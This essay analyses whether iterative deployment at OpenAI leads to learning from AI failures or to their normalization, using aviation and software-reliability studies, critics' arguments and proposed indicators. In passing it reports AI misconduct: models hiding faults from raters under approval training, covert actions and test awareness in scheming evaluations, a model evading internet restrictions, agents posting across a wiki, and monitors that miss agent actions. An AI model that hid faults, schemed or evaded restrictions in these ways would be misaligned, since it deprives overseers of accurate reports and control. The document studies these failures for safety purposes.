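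AI development differs most from aviation in how quickly the product changes. An airline may fly the same type of plane for decades, so a better maintenance check can protect thousands of later flights. Even so, Haunschild and Sullivan's model worked best when it counted only events from the last three years and gave less weight to the older ones among them. Three years before OpenAI released Astra, its best model was GPT-4. The company released GPT-5.4 in March 2026 and three successors by September, which left little time to learn from one model's failures before releasing the next.

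In the same study, airlines that flew few types of plane improved after varied failures, while airlines with more diverse fleets showed no such effect. A simple, familiar system may therefore make learning easier. But the study measured how many types an airline flew at once, not how often it replaced them, so it is only indirect evidence about AI.

Some lessons still apply after a product changes. The airline that found its staff were hurrying had learned about its own management, and that lesson would have applied even if it had replaced every plane. Likewise, an AI company that discovers its deadlines lead reviewers to skip checks could use that knowledge with any future model. But if it learns that a particular instruction stops one model from using passwords without permission, it must test whether the instruction works on the next model.

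## When lessons from one model carry over to the next

Iterative deployment makes the next model safer only if people can see the current model's failures and recover from them, the failures happen often enough to study, and the next model fails in similar ways. For example, when a chatbot invents a legal case, a lawyer can look up the case, the court can disregard it, the developer can count how often this happens, and the next chatbot will probably do it too. A model that helps one user in ten million build a weapon might meet none of these conditions.

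OpenAI accepts that a new model may not be similar enough to earlier ones for their lessons to carry over. In one post, it called insights from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for later ones and said it was cautious about assuming "alignment by default", the idea that current training methods will naturally produce models that behave as people intend. It also wrote there that some failures could be "irrecoverable". OpenAI therefore doesn't dispute the conditions for lessons to carry over. The important questions are how often those conditions hold and whether a developer would notice when they stopped holding.

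### Wentworth's cases against trial and error

In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, John Wentworth (2022) examines how trial and error can break down. He grants that it works well in most technical fields, and thinks humanity would probably survive if it worked for AI too. He concludes that people trying to prevent a catastrophe should focus on the cases where it doesn't work. His argument about where safety research is most useful leaves open how likely those cases are.

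Wentworth's readers already knew of two such cases. AI might suddenly become much more capable, so that the first system after the jump has to be right on the first try. Or a model might behave well to deceive its developers, who would then learn nothing from watching it. Wentworth thought simpler problems were more likely to make trial and error fail.

One of Wentworth's examples is a software executive who pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The developers fix some errors but stop the software from reporting others. Customers have as much trouble as before, and the executive no longer sees it. Wentworth believes that reinforcement learning from human feedback has the same effect. In this method, people rate a model's outputs, and training makes highly rated outputs more likely. A model can earn a better rating by removing a fault or by making it harder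 for the rater to notice. He expects that a company building advanced AI could see early problems, train the model until they seem to be gone, and end up with the same problems in a less visible form.

The experiments by Williams and Carroll show that training on approval can produce this result. Checks not used in training, such as OpenAI's audit of simulated conversations, give some protection. They become less reliable if the developer later trains the model to pass them, because that training can also teach the model to evade them.

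Wentworth considers the objection that organizations reward people for hiding problems all the time, yet humanity has survived. He replies that it was hard to wipe out humanity with 20th-century technology. He thereby concedes that people usually survive hidden failures, so his argument depends on future failures doing far more harm than past ones.

People can miss a danger that nobody is hiding because they don't know what to look for. Wentworth imagines asking an AI for a cheap fusion generator that anyone could build in a garage. The generator works perfectly, and its inventor shares the plans online without asking whether someone could turn it into a bomb. Testing it as a power source would not reveal whether it could be used that way. The example poses a problem for one of OpenAI's fallbacks, which is to release technologies that a dangerous AI has developed instead of the AI itself.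 The developer would still have to work out what people could do with those technologies.

Feedback can also come too late. Leaded gasoline made engines run more smoothly but damaged people's minds. A laboratory test would not have revealed that damage, because detecting it took decades of widespread use. Emotional dependence on chatbots could be similar. Deployment Simulation can count replies that encourage dependence, but individual replies don't reveal how years of such conversations affect someone.

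A developer who asks an AI what to look for may be unable to judge its answer. Wentworth compares this developer to a medieval lord whose enemy is making gunpowder. If one adviser warns that the powder will explode and another says it is for a harmless ceremony, the lord can't tell who is right because he knows too little chemistry. Trial and error works even less well when people are unsure what they want. Wentworth quotes another safety researcher, Paul Christiano, who says that someone can find out by experiment how to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but not how to help Bob decide whether he should.

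Trial and error can still help in these cases, and it works better the more quickly and clearly people learn the result. Researchers can often turn a hidden problem into one they can study, as OpenAI did by planting a forbidden shortcut near a hard hacking problem. A developer who must get one decisive attempt right can also learn beforehand, as aircraft designers do by using wind tunnels and test pilots before the first passenger flight.

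*Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025), a response to Wentworth, considers a more hopeful path. A developer would start with a fairly powerful AI that accepts correction in situations resembling its training, then carefully improve it until it accepts correction everywhere. Even this essay calls an attempt to build a superintelligence that accepts correction reckless and likely to fail. Similarity is again the difficulty, because an AI's good behavior in familiar situations is weak evidence of how it will behave in unfamiliar ones.

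### What a good record can prove

Engineers who build software for aircraft and railways have long had to judge a new product by the record of an earlier one. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) examined how much confidence such a record can justify.

In tests of a command and control system, engineers fixed each fault as it appeared. After 40 failures and 6,380 units of running time, the estimated average time to the next failure was 289 units. After 130 failures and 74,364 units, it was 1,054. Total running time had increased nearly 12 times, but the estimated time to the next failure had increased less than four times. Frequent faults show up first, so each later fault takes longer to find and fixing it improves the software less. In data from some other large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only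 about once in 5,000 years of running.

If AI models follow the same pattern, a developer's early successes will make learning by release look more effective than it will be later. The remaining faults will be rare but can still be severe. A new model or a repair may also introduce new faults. Littlewood and Strigini saw no limit to how much a bad fix could reduce a program's reliability. They wrote that engineers could be confident in a fix only after running the software for a long time without seeing the fix cause a failure.

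The rule of three shows how long a record without disasters must be to rule out a given level of risk. If the chance of a disaster is p each day, the chance of n days without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the upper limit on p at 95% confidence, which is about 3/n. After 10,000 days without a disaster, we can be 95% confident that the daily chance of one is below about 3 in 10,000.

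After more than 27 years without a disaster, the rule can only show that the daily chance of one is below about 3 in 10,000, or about 10% a year, which is weak reassurance. The rule also assumes that neither the system nor its use changes during those years. If a developer replaces its model after 60 days, the model's own record can only show that the daily chance of disaster is below about 5%. The records of earlier models provide some evidence too, but the rule gives no way to decide how much.

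Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar result by another method. Someone with no prior opinion of a system who sees it run for 1,000 hours without failure should think there is an even chance that it will fail in the next 1,000 hours.

They cite a standard for critical systems on passenger aircraft of less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. No one could test a single aircraft that long, since a billion hours is more than 100,000 years. An AI developer could reach that total in 1,000 hours by running a million copies of an agent at once. But the copies have the same faults and only encounter the world as it is during those 1,000 hours. If someone invents a new kind of attack the following month, all million copies may be vulnerable to it, and the billion safe hours would not have revealed this.

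The number of safe releases is even weaker evidence. If all n of a company's products have succeeded, and we had no opinion of its methods beforehand, the expected chance that the next will succeed is (n + 1)/(n + 2). For a company with 12 releases and no disaster, this is 13/14, which leaves a 7% chance of disaster with the next release. Littlewood and Strigini thought the formula was probably too optimistic, because it assumes that the next product resembles the earlier ones. They pointed out that nobody had a convincing measure of how similar two pieces of software were. AI developers have no agreed measure for models either, so nobody can check a company's claim that its next model is only a small step.

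They advised people building trustworthy systems to keep each design simple and change as little as possible from one that people already trust. Robert Trager's remark that iterative deployment works best with frequent releases and small changes follows the same principle. A developer that makes a large change needs evidence from elsewhere, and a safety case would have to explain what that evidence is and why it applies to the new model.

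### A model of total harm

Even when lessons do carry over, total harm can rise. A simple model shows how (its numbers are illustrative and do not come from any company). The expected harm from a failure is the failure rate, multiplied by the amount of use, multiplied by the average harm per failure. From one model to the next, expected harm therefore changes by a factor of

r × n × g

where r is the failure rate after repairs relative to the rate before them, n is the growth in use, and g is the growth in harm per failure. If the product is above 1, harm rises.

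| Situation | r | n | g | Change in expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs work and each failure does more harm | 0.4 | 2 | 1.5 | +20% |
| Repairs work and each failure does the same harm | 0.4 | 2 | 1 | −20% |
| Complacency weakens repairs and each failure does the same harm | 0.55 | 2 | 1 | +10% |

In the top row, the developer has cut failures per use by 60%. Total harm still rises, because people use the new model twice as much and each failure does 50% more harm. To keep total harm level, the developer would have to cut failures per use by two-thirds.

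If this pattern repeated over four releases, the failure rate would fall by 97% while total harm doubled. A critic could then rightly point to the growing damage, even though the developer's staff had an excellent record of repairs.

The bottom row shows that a little complacency can turn a 20% fall in harm into a 10% rise. The developer removes 45% of failures instead of 60%, perhaps because reviewers label more of them "low severity" and leave their causes alone. Staff would still see progress, since failures are becoming rarer. An organization can thus learn from its failures and normalize them at the same time.

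A defender of early release could object that total harm is the wrong measure. In the top row, harm per use falls by 40%, so each user is safer, and twice as much use presumably brings more benefit. This objection is good when the people who benefit also bear the harm and can recover from it, as with a chatbot that gives wrong recipes. It is much weaker when failures hurt outsiders, such as a company whose systems an agent attacks, or when the damage is permanent.

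Astra's results give a rough idea of r. In OpenAI's tests on past staff tasks, the monitor flagged less than half as many serious failures for Astra as for GPT-5.6 Sol, which would make r about 0.47. At that value, total harm would rise if the product of use and harm per failure grew by a factor of more than about 2.1. Astra's awareness of being tested makes this figure uncertain. The value of r can also exceed 1, as it did in OpenAI's forecast for Sol.

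The harm per failure is the hardest of the three to estimate, because a few severe failures can dominate the average. Suppose 999 failures cost $100 each and one costs $10 million. The average is about $10,100, but a developer that had seen only the 999 would estimate it at $100. The model also leaves out new kinds of failure, which have no earlier rate to compare with, so the developer has to add any harm they do separately.

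The three quantities are also not independent. When an agent fails less often, people use it more and trust it with more valuable systems, so a fall in r can raise n and g. This would happen at the company in Rehberger's warning, which lets its agent make larger and larger payments without approval. Repairs alone cannot prevent this, so the developer or its customers would also have to limit what the agent can reach.

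### Robinson's objection and OpenAI's reply

David Robinson opposes iterative deployment largely because the harm from each failure is growing, in his view. He spent three and a half years at OpenAI, where he helped draft the Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for managing severe risks from its models, and oversaw the safety reports for 12 major launches. He explained his resignation in an Atlantic essay, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". The Express Tribune's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026) reported the essay's publication that October.

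Robinson argued that iterative deployment "guarantees periodic failures", according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’*. NDTV Profit's *Inside OpenAI’s Latest Safety Lead Exit* reports that he also believed these failures could become more serious as AI systems become more capable. His examples included the Hugging Face attack and a later incident in which a model got around restrictions on its internet access.

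Taken literally, the guarantee applies to almost anything that people use enough, including airliners. But it has stronger implications for iterative deployment, which relies on failures for information. A developer that plans to strengthen its safeguards after each failure must be able to survive every one of them. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* quotes Robinson's warning that an irreversible loss of control over AI would do much more harm than "any single meltdown" of a reactor.

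In a radio interview, WBOI's *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026), Robinson said iterative deployment had worked well for chatbots. But he said agents that act in the world need far more rigor and redundancy than the systems of even a few months earlier. He worried about attacks on power and water supplies, and most of all about a loss of control, though he thought that danger was probably still some way off.

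He wants AI companies to adopt the layered precautions of airports and nuclear plants, where one tired mechanic cannot cause a crash by checking the wrong box. OpenAI said in its March 2025 post that it drew on the same fields and that all its layers of defense would have to fail before an incident could occur. But thezvi quotes Robinson as writing that, as far as he knew, he never met a colleague at OpenAI who had experience keeping airplanes or nuclear reactors safe.

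Redundancy may also protect less well in AI than in those industries. If two safeguards each miss one failure in 100, and their misses are independent, both will miss only one in 10,000. Littlewood and Strigini warned that software rarely works this way. When separate teams wrote programs for the same task, the programs tended to fail on the same difficult inputs, so combining them helped much less than this calculation suggests. A model and its AI monitor could likewise share a blind spot, especially if the same company trained both.

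This is one reason to take Robinson's other demand seriously. Before anyone builds much more capable systems, he wants new science to ensure that models make safe choices when nobody is watching. He told The Ezra Klein Show, as quoted by thezvi, that researchers "don't know how" to do alignment, and that the problem isn't a lack of effort or resources. If he is right, developers can fix individual failures without knowing whether the fixes will hold in a more capable model.

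OpenAI replied that it keeps its models from becoming more capable than it can safely manage. It said, "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". According to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*, the company also said it was working with more outside evaluators and improving real-time monitoring to catch bad behavior earlier in training.

Robinson and OpenAI disagree most about g, the rate at which harm per failure grows. Robinson expects harm per failure to grow faster than the company's safeguards can improve, while OpenAI says it can keep capability, and so potential harm, within what it can manage. They also disagree about r. OpenAI expects better monitoring and evaluation to keep making failures rarer, but Robinson doubts that success with today's models will carry over to smarter ones. OpenAI can also lower n by holding back a model, since a model that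 nobody uses can't fail in use. Neither side has published an estimate of g.

A pause answers the charge that OpenAI releases whatever it builds, but it answers Robinson less fully, because the company has to know when to pause. If it pauses after an incident, it is still relying on failures that people can see and recover from. Holding back a public release also doesn't remove the risk from internal testing, as the attack on Hugging Face showed.

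Some OpenAI staff share part of Robinson's concern. Joshua Achiam called the core of the critique "substantial and correct", and said that safety practices suited to the models of 2025 could no longer prevent serious incidents. Zvi Mowshowitz thought even this understated the problem. He said that companies should have prepared for newer models in advance, and that the precautions used at airports and power plants would not be enough for superintelligence.

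An OpenAI employee who posts as roon defended iterative deployment as "a massive success". Roon argued that if AI has now become too dangerous to scale much further, the industry will have learned this from iterative deployment. That may be true, and it would count in the method's favor. But this warning comes in time only if the harm per failure grows gradually enough for people to recognize the danger before a failure they cannot undo.

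Roon was replying to Miles Brundage, who had come to regret helping to spread the idea of iterative deployment. Brundage had defended the GPT-2 release as an example of it, and he still thought developers should learn from experience what they cannot learn any other way. But he objected to releasing models with flaws the developer already knows about when this speeds up the release without speeding up the learning. Such a release adds to n without reducing r.

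## Measurements that would tell learning from normalization

To outsiders, a developer that learns from its failures can look much like one that has grown used to them. Both find problems, publish accounts of them, announce fixes and release another model. To tell them apart, we need measurements that would differ depending on whether learning or normalization dominates.

### Why incident counts fit both accounts

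The number of incidents can rise because the model fails more often, more people use it, monitoring has improved, or staff have become more willing to report what they see. It can fall because the developer has repaired faults, or because staff no longer think the faults are worth reporting.

When a company starts searching more thoroughly for failures, it will find more of them even if the model has not changed. OpenAI, for example, uses AI judges to look for misalignment in millions of conversations, and the judges have found some problems that users apparently could not perceive.

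The number of published reports has the same weakness. A company may publish more because it has become more candid, because it has more failures to report, or because journalists have already found them. Barkett and colleagues conceded that other public signs are ambiguous too, and thought the full record of normalization exists only after the disaster it predicts. That may be too pessimistic, because before Challenger's last flight an investigator could already have compared NASA's decisions with its engineers' original expectations.

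### Seven indicators

The indicators below are more useful because learning and normalization predict different results for each:

| Indicator | If learning dominates | If normalization dominates |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrence rate, by kind of failure | Falls after a repair and stays low in later models | Climbs back, or related failures replace the old one |
| Time to detect | Falls, even for unfamiliar failures | Falls only for failures that have already caused trouble, or rises |
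| Time to stop | Falls, because staff stop an agent while they are still unsure | Rises, because staff wait for proof of harm |
| Share of root-cause repairs | Rises or stays high | Falls as staff rely on patches |
| Share of minor failures investigated | Holds up as the number of failures grows | Falls as minor failures become familiar |
| Severity over time | Severe failures become rarer per unit of exposure | Staff tolerate increasingly severe failures |
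| Limits set in advance | Staff stop at the limit and change it only after new safety evidence | Staff waive or raise the limit after a model exceeds it |

Whether a failure counts as a recurrence depends on how broadly the developer defines the category. If the category is "deleting files with this command", an agent that overwrites a file has committed a new kind of failure, and the repair looks perfect. If the category is "ignoring the user", almost every failure is a recurrence. The developer should therefore set its categories before it makes the repair. This is practical, since OpenAI already uses 20 fixed categories in Deployment Simulation.

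Time to detect should run from the failure until someone with the authority to act understands it. An alert that nobody understands should not count as detection. OpenAI acknowledged in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that one team had seen early signs whose significance was not apparent to the leaders who later handled a related security incident.

An average time to detect can also mislead. Suppose a company has found ten failures, each after one hour. It then searches its old records and finds another that went unnoticed for 1,000 hours. Its average rises from 1 hour to about 92, even though its detection has improved. The company can avoid this by grouping failures by when they happened and reporting the share found within a day.

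Companies should measure time to stop up to the agent's last unwanted action. OpenAI warns developers who use its safety alerts that a successfully registered block does not confirm that the agent stopped or that anyone reversed its earlier actions. A company that measures only how quickly it sends the order to stop could report a time of a few seconds even if the agent kept working for an hour.

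To decide whether a repair reached the root cause, the developer needs to test related failures as well as the one it saw. OpenAI and Apollo Research ran a similar check on covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports that they trained o3 and o4-mini to reason about rules against scheming before acting. Across a diverse set of tests, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. A fall across many tests is better evidence of a root-cause repair than a fall on one. However, some serious failures remained, and OpenAI cautioned that the models' ability to recognize tests might have affected the results.

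The share of minor failures investigated is harder to measure, because staff may not report failures that seem trivial. In its *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), OpenAI asks employees who are unsure whether something counts as misconduct to "tell us anyway". AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, notes that the policy has a separate category for AI safety concerns and promises an acknowledgment within two business days. A company could check whether staff follow such a policy by comparing their reports with the failures its monitor flags. If staff reports of minor failures fall by half while the monitor flags as many as before, staff may have grown used to these failures.

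The number of severe failures per unit of exposure is a better measure of severity than their share of all incidents. If 4 of 40 incidents are severe in one year and 8 of 160 in the next, the share has halved but the number has doubled. The share may have fallen only because the company got better at finding trivial failures. The company should also rate the harm each failure could reasonably have done, or a run of near misses will look like falling severity.

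Limits set in advance show most directly whether standards have drifted. Under a rule OpenAI adopted after the attack on Hugging Face, responders to the most severe monitoring alerts are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. To check whether staff follow the rule, an outsider would need to know how many such alerts there were, how many led to a pause, and how many were dismissed as false. Someone independent should also recheck a random sample of the dismissed alerts, since responders under pressure can appear to follow the rule by dismissing alerts too readily.

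Some of these indicators are more informative than others. Faster detection is weak evidence of learning, because a company can buy a better monitor and still tolerate the problems it finds, as NASA tolerated the erosion it kept finding. A recurrence is stronger evidence against learning, because it shows that a repair failed, although even a careful developer will sometimes misjudge a cause.

### Correcting for exposure and detection

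Suppose a company reports 40 incidents one year and 80 the next. Over the same period, use of its models grows fourfold and the share of incidents it detects rises from 50% to 80%. The true number of incidents is the reported number divided by the share detected:

first year: 40 / 0.5 = 80

second year: 80 / 0.8 = 100

The reported number of incidents has doubled, but the true number has risen by 25%. Use has grown fourfold, so the rate per unit of use is (100 / 80) / 4, or about 31% of its old level. The company has become much better at preventing incidents, although more of them now happen.

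This conclusion depends heavily on the share detected. The table below keeps the reported incidents at 40 and 80, and the growth in use at fourfold:

| Share detected, first year | Share detected, second year | True incidents, first year | True incidents, second year | New rate as a share of the old |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 80 | 100 | 31% |
| 50% | 50% | 80 | 160 | 50% |
| 80% | 40% | 50 | 200 | 100% |
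| 80% | 20% | 50 | 400 | 200% |

The same two published figures could therefore come from a company whose incident rate has fallen by more than two-thirds or from one whose rate has doubled. The results in the last two rows could occur if staff stopped reporting familiar failures, or if agents got better at hiding what they did.

A developer can estimate the share of failures it detects by planting some and counting how many its monitor catches, but the estimate will be imprecise if it plants only a few. If the monitor catches 8 out of 10, the 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from about 44% to 97%, so the 80 reported incidents could represent about 82 to 180 real ones. If it catches 80 out of 100, the range narrows to about 92 to 113. Testers can plant only failures they have thought of, and the monitor will probably miss a larger share of the ones they haven't.

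Another method, which ecologists use to count wild animals, compares two searches. Suppose a monitor finds 60 failures, staff find 40, and 30 appear on both lists. The monitor found 30 of the 40 that staff found, or 75%. If it also found 75% of all failures, there were 60 / 0.75 = 80 in total, and both searches missed ten. This works only if the searches are independent. If staff and the monitor tend to miss the same subtle failures, the lists overlap too much and the estimate is too low.

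The unit of exposure also matters. If the number of agent sessions grows fourfold and each session lasts three times as long, agent hours grow twelvefold. In the original example, the new rate would then be 31% of the old one per session, but only about 10% per hour. Either unit can be reasonable, but a developer that chooses between them after seeing the results can pick the more flattering one.

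### A Bayesian example

Several indicators may point in different directions, but we can combine them using Bayes' rule. We start with the odds that an explanation is right. To update them for a piece of evidence, we multiply them by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the explanation is right divided by its probability if the rival explanation is right.

Suppose we think it equally likely that learning or normalization dominates at a company, so the odds are 1 to 1. We then learn that the company has begun to detect failures faster but that a failure it had repaired returned within months. With invented numbers, the calculation is:

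| Evidence | Probability under learning | Probability under normalization | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster detection | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| Recurrence within months | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

Faster detection alone raises the odds of learning to 1.6, a probability of about 62%. The recurrence then lowers the odds to 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64, a probability of 0.64 / 1.64, or about 39%. The recurrence outweighs the faster detection because it is stronger evidence for normalization than faster detection is for learning.

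This evidence wouldn't settle an argument between people who started with very different views. Someone who was 80% confident that learning was taking place would still be about 72% confident afterwards. People could also dispute the probabilities, since nobody has measured them for AI companies. A defender and a critic of iterative deployment could each write down theirs before the next incident, so that neither could later claim to have expected whatever happened.

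Multiplying the ratios assumes that the indicators are independent once we know which process dominates, but they may not be. Suppose one new monitor both detects failures and stops the agents automatically, so detection and stopping speed up together. If we counted each improvement as separate evidence with a ratio of 1.6, we would be 72% confident in learning. But the second improvement adds no evidence beyond the first, so our confidence should still be 62%.

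Dependence can also change the meaning of a recurrence. Suppose companies where normalization dominates often treat fast detection as a substitute for repair. Among those that detect failures faster, the probability of a recurrence might be 0.7, against 0.3 among the rest, which keeps the overall figure at 0.5. Where learning dominates, the probability is 0.2 regardless of detection speed. The ratio for the recurrence is then 0.2 / 0.7, and the probability of learning falls to about 31%. If the 0.7 and 0.3 were swapped, it would be about 52%. The figures in the table are the same in all three cases, so we would also need to know how often the two indicators occur together to determine which answer is right.

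A company can learn about one kind of failure while growing used to another. The example treats learning and normalization as mutually exclusive, so it would be better to do the calculation separately for each kind of failure.

### Who controls the data

In 2026, outsiders have four main sources of data on AI failures. All four leave out figures that these calculations need:

| Source | Who controls it | What is missing |
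|---|---|---|
| Company incident reports | The developer | Exposure, the share detected, and the cases the company did not publish |
| Public incident databases | Independent groups that collect news reports and submissions | Most internal failures, and exposure |
| Mandatory reports | Regulators, who depend on what developers submit | Public access, and most failures without serious harm |
| Outside assessors | The assessor and the developer, by agreement | Measurements over several models, and a free choice of what to examine |

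OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* on September 16, together with six reports of unexpected or concerning behavior. Any employee can flag a case, and safety staff decide whether to disclose it. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*, the company aims to publish within 6 business days if a case is ready for disclosure and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Cases that need a larger investigation have no fixed timetable. An outsider could check whether OpenAI meets its deadlines, but would also need to know how many cases it had moved to the track with no deadline.

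These reports can be detailed without showing whether failures are becoming rarer. CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* reported OpenAI's warning that the six cases do not show how often misalignment occurs and are not a complete account. The oldest case dated from October 2025, 11 months before publication. Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot AI also reported similar incidents months after they happened, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*.

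Questionnaires are even less informative. In the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, a developer answers "yes" when asked whether it uses incident reports to help identify risks. A company that investigates every report and one that skims a few could both give that answer.

Outsiders sometimes find what a developer has not published. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a dormant German wiki. The researchers rebuilt the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history. OpenAI had known about the episode but did not regard it as a security incident.

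Independent discoveries like this one could help estimate what share of its incidents a company doesn't disclose. If outsiders found ten incidents on their own and the company had already disclosed four of them, it would probably have disclosed about 40% of incidents of that type. The estimate would cover only incidents that leave traces on other people's systems. Public databases such as the AI Incident Database could hold the outsiders' list, but they would need to record who found each incident first, so that independent discoveries could be separated from the company's own disclosures.

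Mandatory reporting should reduce a developer's freedom to choose what to disclose. OpenAI has signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which sets deadlines of 5 days for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. But the reports go to the authorities, not the public, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. The deadlines also start only when the company becomes aware of the event, so a company that takes six months to notice a breach can still report it on time. The Next Web points out that the wiki episode fits neither category cleanly. The code is therefore least likely to cover the minor failures that would reveal normalization earliest.

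California's lawsuit against OpenAI has produced a widely quoted count of about 80 incidents, but no rate. The attorney general's office says OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions about them, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). Even if the count is right, nobody can tell whether the problem was growing or shrinking without knowing when each incident happened, how serious it was and how many hours the agents had run.

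### The embedded assessors

Outside assessors could fill some of these gaps by examining records that a company does not publish. OpenAI has supported independent tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4. Such tests can show what a model does shortly before release, but not how staff respond when it fails. An embedded assessor, who works inside the company, can in principle study both.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which works on keeping AI systems under control, tried this at OpenAI in the summer of 2026. Each sent one researcher, who had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. They found several weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions. The pilot showed that outsiders can find what a company has missed. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find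 flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public received a broad summary. OpenAI said it had patched the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two organizations had not verified this.

In September, Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

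METR's task is the most useful for correcting incident counts. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run for misaligned behavior, including failures that the company's tests and monitors may have missed. If METR reports how many failures it found and how many of those OpenAI already knew about, others could estimate the share that OpenAI detects. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) reports that METR can set its own priorities within that run. A second assessment, of the monitoring itself, still depends on METR and OpenAI agreeing on its scope.

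Apollo will place six researchers at OpenAI for four months. They will assess whether training rewarded models for subverting their developers' controls, whether strong tests can provoke subversion, whether models have attempted it during internal use, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it. Under the publication terms quoted by thezvi, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but "not simply because a finding is unfavorable". Apollo can explain how such removals affect its conclusions. This is an improvement on the summer pilot, when METR and Redwood could not disclose removals from their summary.

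Transluce will spend six weeks examining the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests. It also plans a longer assessment in early 2027, with information on how test results affect release decisions. This is the closest any of the agreements comes to checking whether OpenAI keeps limits it has set in advance. Goodfire will use interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, to find problems during training. That could help distinguish fixes to root causes from patches. But Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and thezvi thought the arrangement looked a lot like contract work.

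The main weakness of these agreements is that no assessor is assigned to track failures from discovery to repair and then check whether they recur. According to thezvi, METR had asked to analyze internal incidents, and none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. The engagements of known length are also short, while recurrence can only be measured over several models.

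In WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, the founder of Nightingale, objected that none of the four assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. Apollo must go through OpenAI to have substantive conversations with employees who lack prior approval. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

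These restrictions matter more for detecting normalization than for testing models. An assessor can study a model's behavior from logs and experiments without speaking to anyone. But when staff no longer think a failure is worth reporting, the official records may contain no trace of it. The evidence is more likely to be in a casual message or the memory of someone who once objected.

### Studies that could settle causation

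Even with good data, a falling failure rate after an incident would not prove that the company had learned from it. If the incident happened in an unusually bad month, the next month would probably have been better anyway. The company might also have changed its monitor or released a different kind of model at the same time.

Researchers could remove the effect of a changing monitor by running the same monitor on records from before and after the incident. OpenAI did part of this after the Hugging Face attack, when it searched old training records with its latest monitoring methods. But it had improved the monitor specifically to recognize the behavior seen in the attack, so the results are weaker evidence about other kinds of failure. A fair comparison would use fixed definitions and cover several months both before and after the incident.

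A comparison with another developer would help exclude changes that affected the whole industry. Suppose serious unauthorized actions fall from 10 to 5 per 100,000 agent hours at a company that had an incident, and from 10 to 8 at a competitor. If both companies would otherwise have improved equally, the incident accounts for a fall of 3, not 5. Using common tests has a precedent in 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models. But the competitor may also learn from the incident, as airlines did from each other's accidents, which would make the incident's effect look too small. And because there are few leading developers, chance differences between them could easily be mistaken for an effect of the incident.

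Comparing kinds of failure within one company avoids some of these problems. If an agent breaks into another company's systems and only that kind of break-in becomes rarer afterward, the developer probably just blocked the route it used. If agents also stop using passwords without permission and deleting files they should leave alone, the developer has probably fixed an underlying cause.

An experiment would give stronger evidence. A developer could group 200 minor failures by their apparent cause, then choose half of the groups at random for a full investigation and handle the rest as usual. Suppose each half contains 100 failures, and 12 of the investigated failures recur within six months, against 25 of the others. If the failures were independent, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time. The experiment would show whether investigating small failures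 prevents later ones, which the airline studies could not establish. The developer would have to exclude failures that might do serious harm, since it should investigate all of those.

A company could test for normalization by asking its release reviewers to rate the severity of the same 30 past failures every year, using descriptions that leave out the outcomes and are mixed with new cases. If the average rating of the old cases kept falling, the reviewers' standards would have changed. The company should then ask the reviewers for their reasons. A lower rating may be justified if new evidence shows that a failure is less dangerous than it seemed, but not if the reviewers have merely seen more failures like it.

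Barkett and colleagues suggest using the testimony of people who have left AI companies, including Daniel Kokotajlo, Jan Leike and William Saunders, all formerly of OpenAI. Researchers would place their accounts on a single timeline alongside safety policy revisions and competitive events. Agreement between independent accounts would support the case for normalization. But people who resign over safety are more likely than their colleagues to think that standards have slipped, so researchers should also interview those who stayed.

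None of these designs would show that a developer had to release a model to learn, which Brundage doubted in cases where the flaws were already known. To test this, a developer could record where it first found each failure (in public use, internal use or closed testing) and whether it already knew of the failure at release. For each failure that public use exposed, the developer could rerun its earlier tests and simulations to see whether they would have found it. If most lessons were like calculator hacking, which a simulation could have caught, better testing before release could teach developers much of what they now learn from the public.

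## The incidents of 2025 and 2026 tested against both accounts

Nobody outside the AI companies has the data to calculate these indicators in full. But OpenAI has published enough dates and decisions to check a few of them, mainly how quickly it noticed and stopped each failure and whether a related failure followed.

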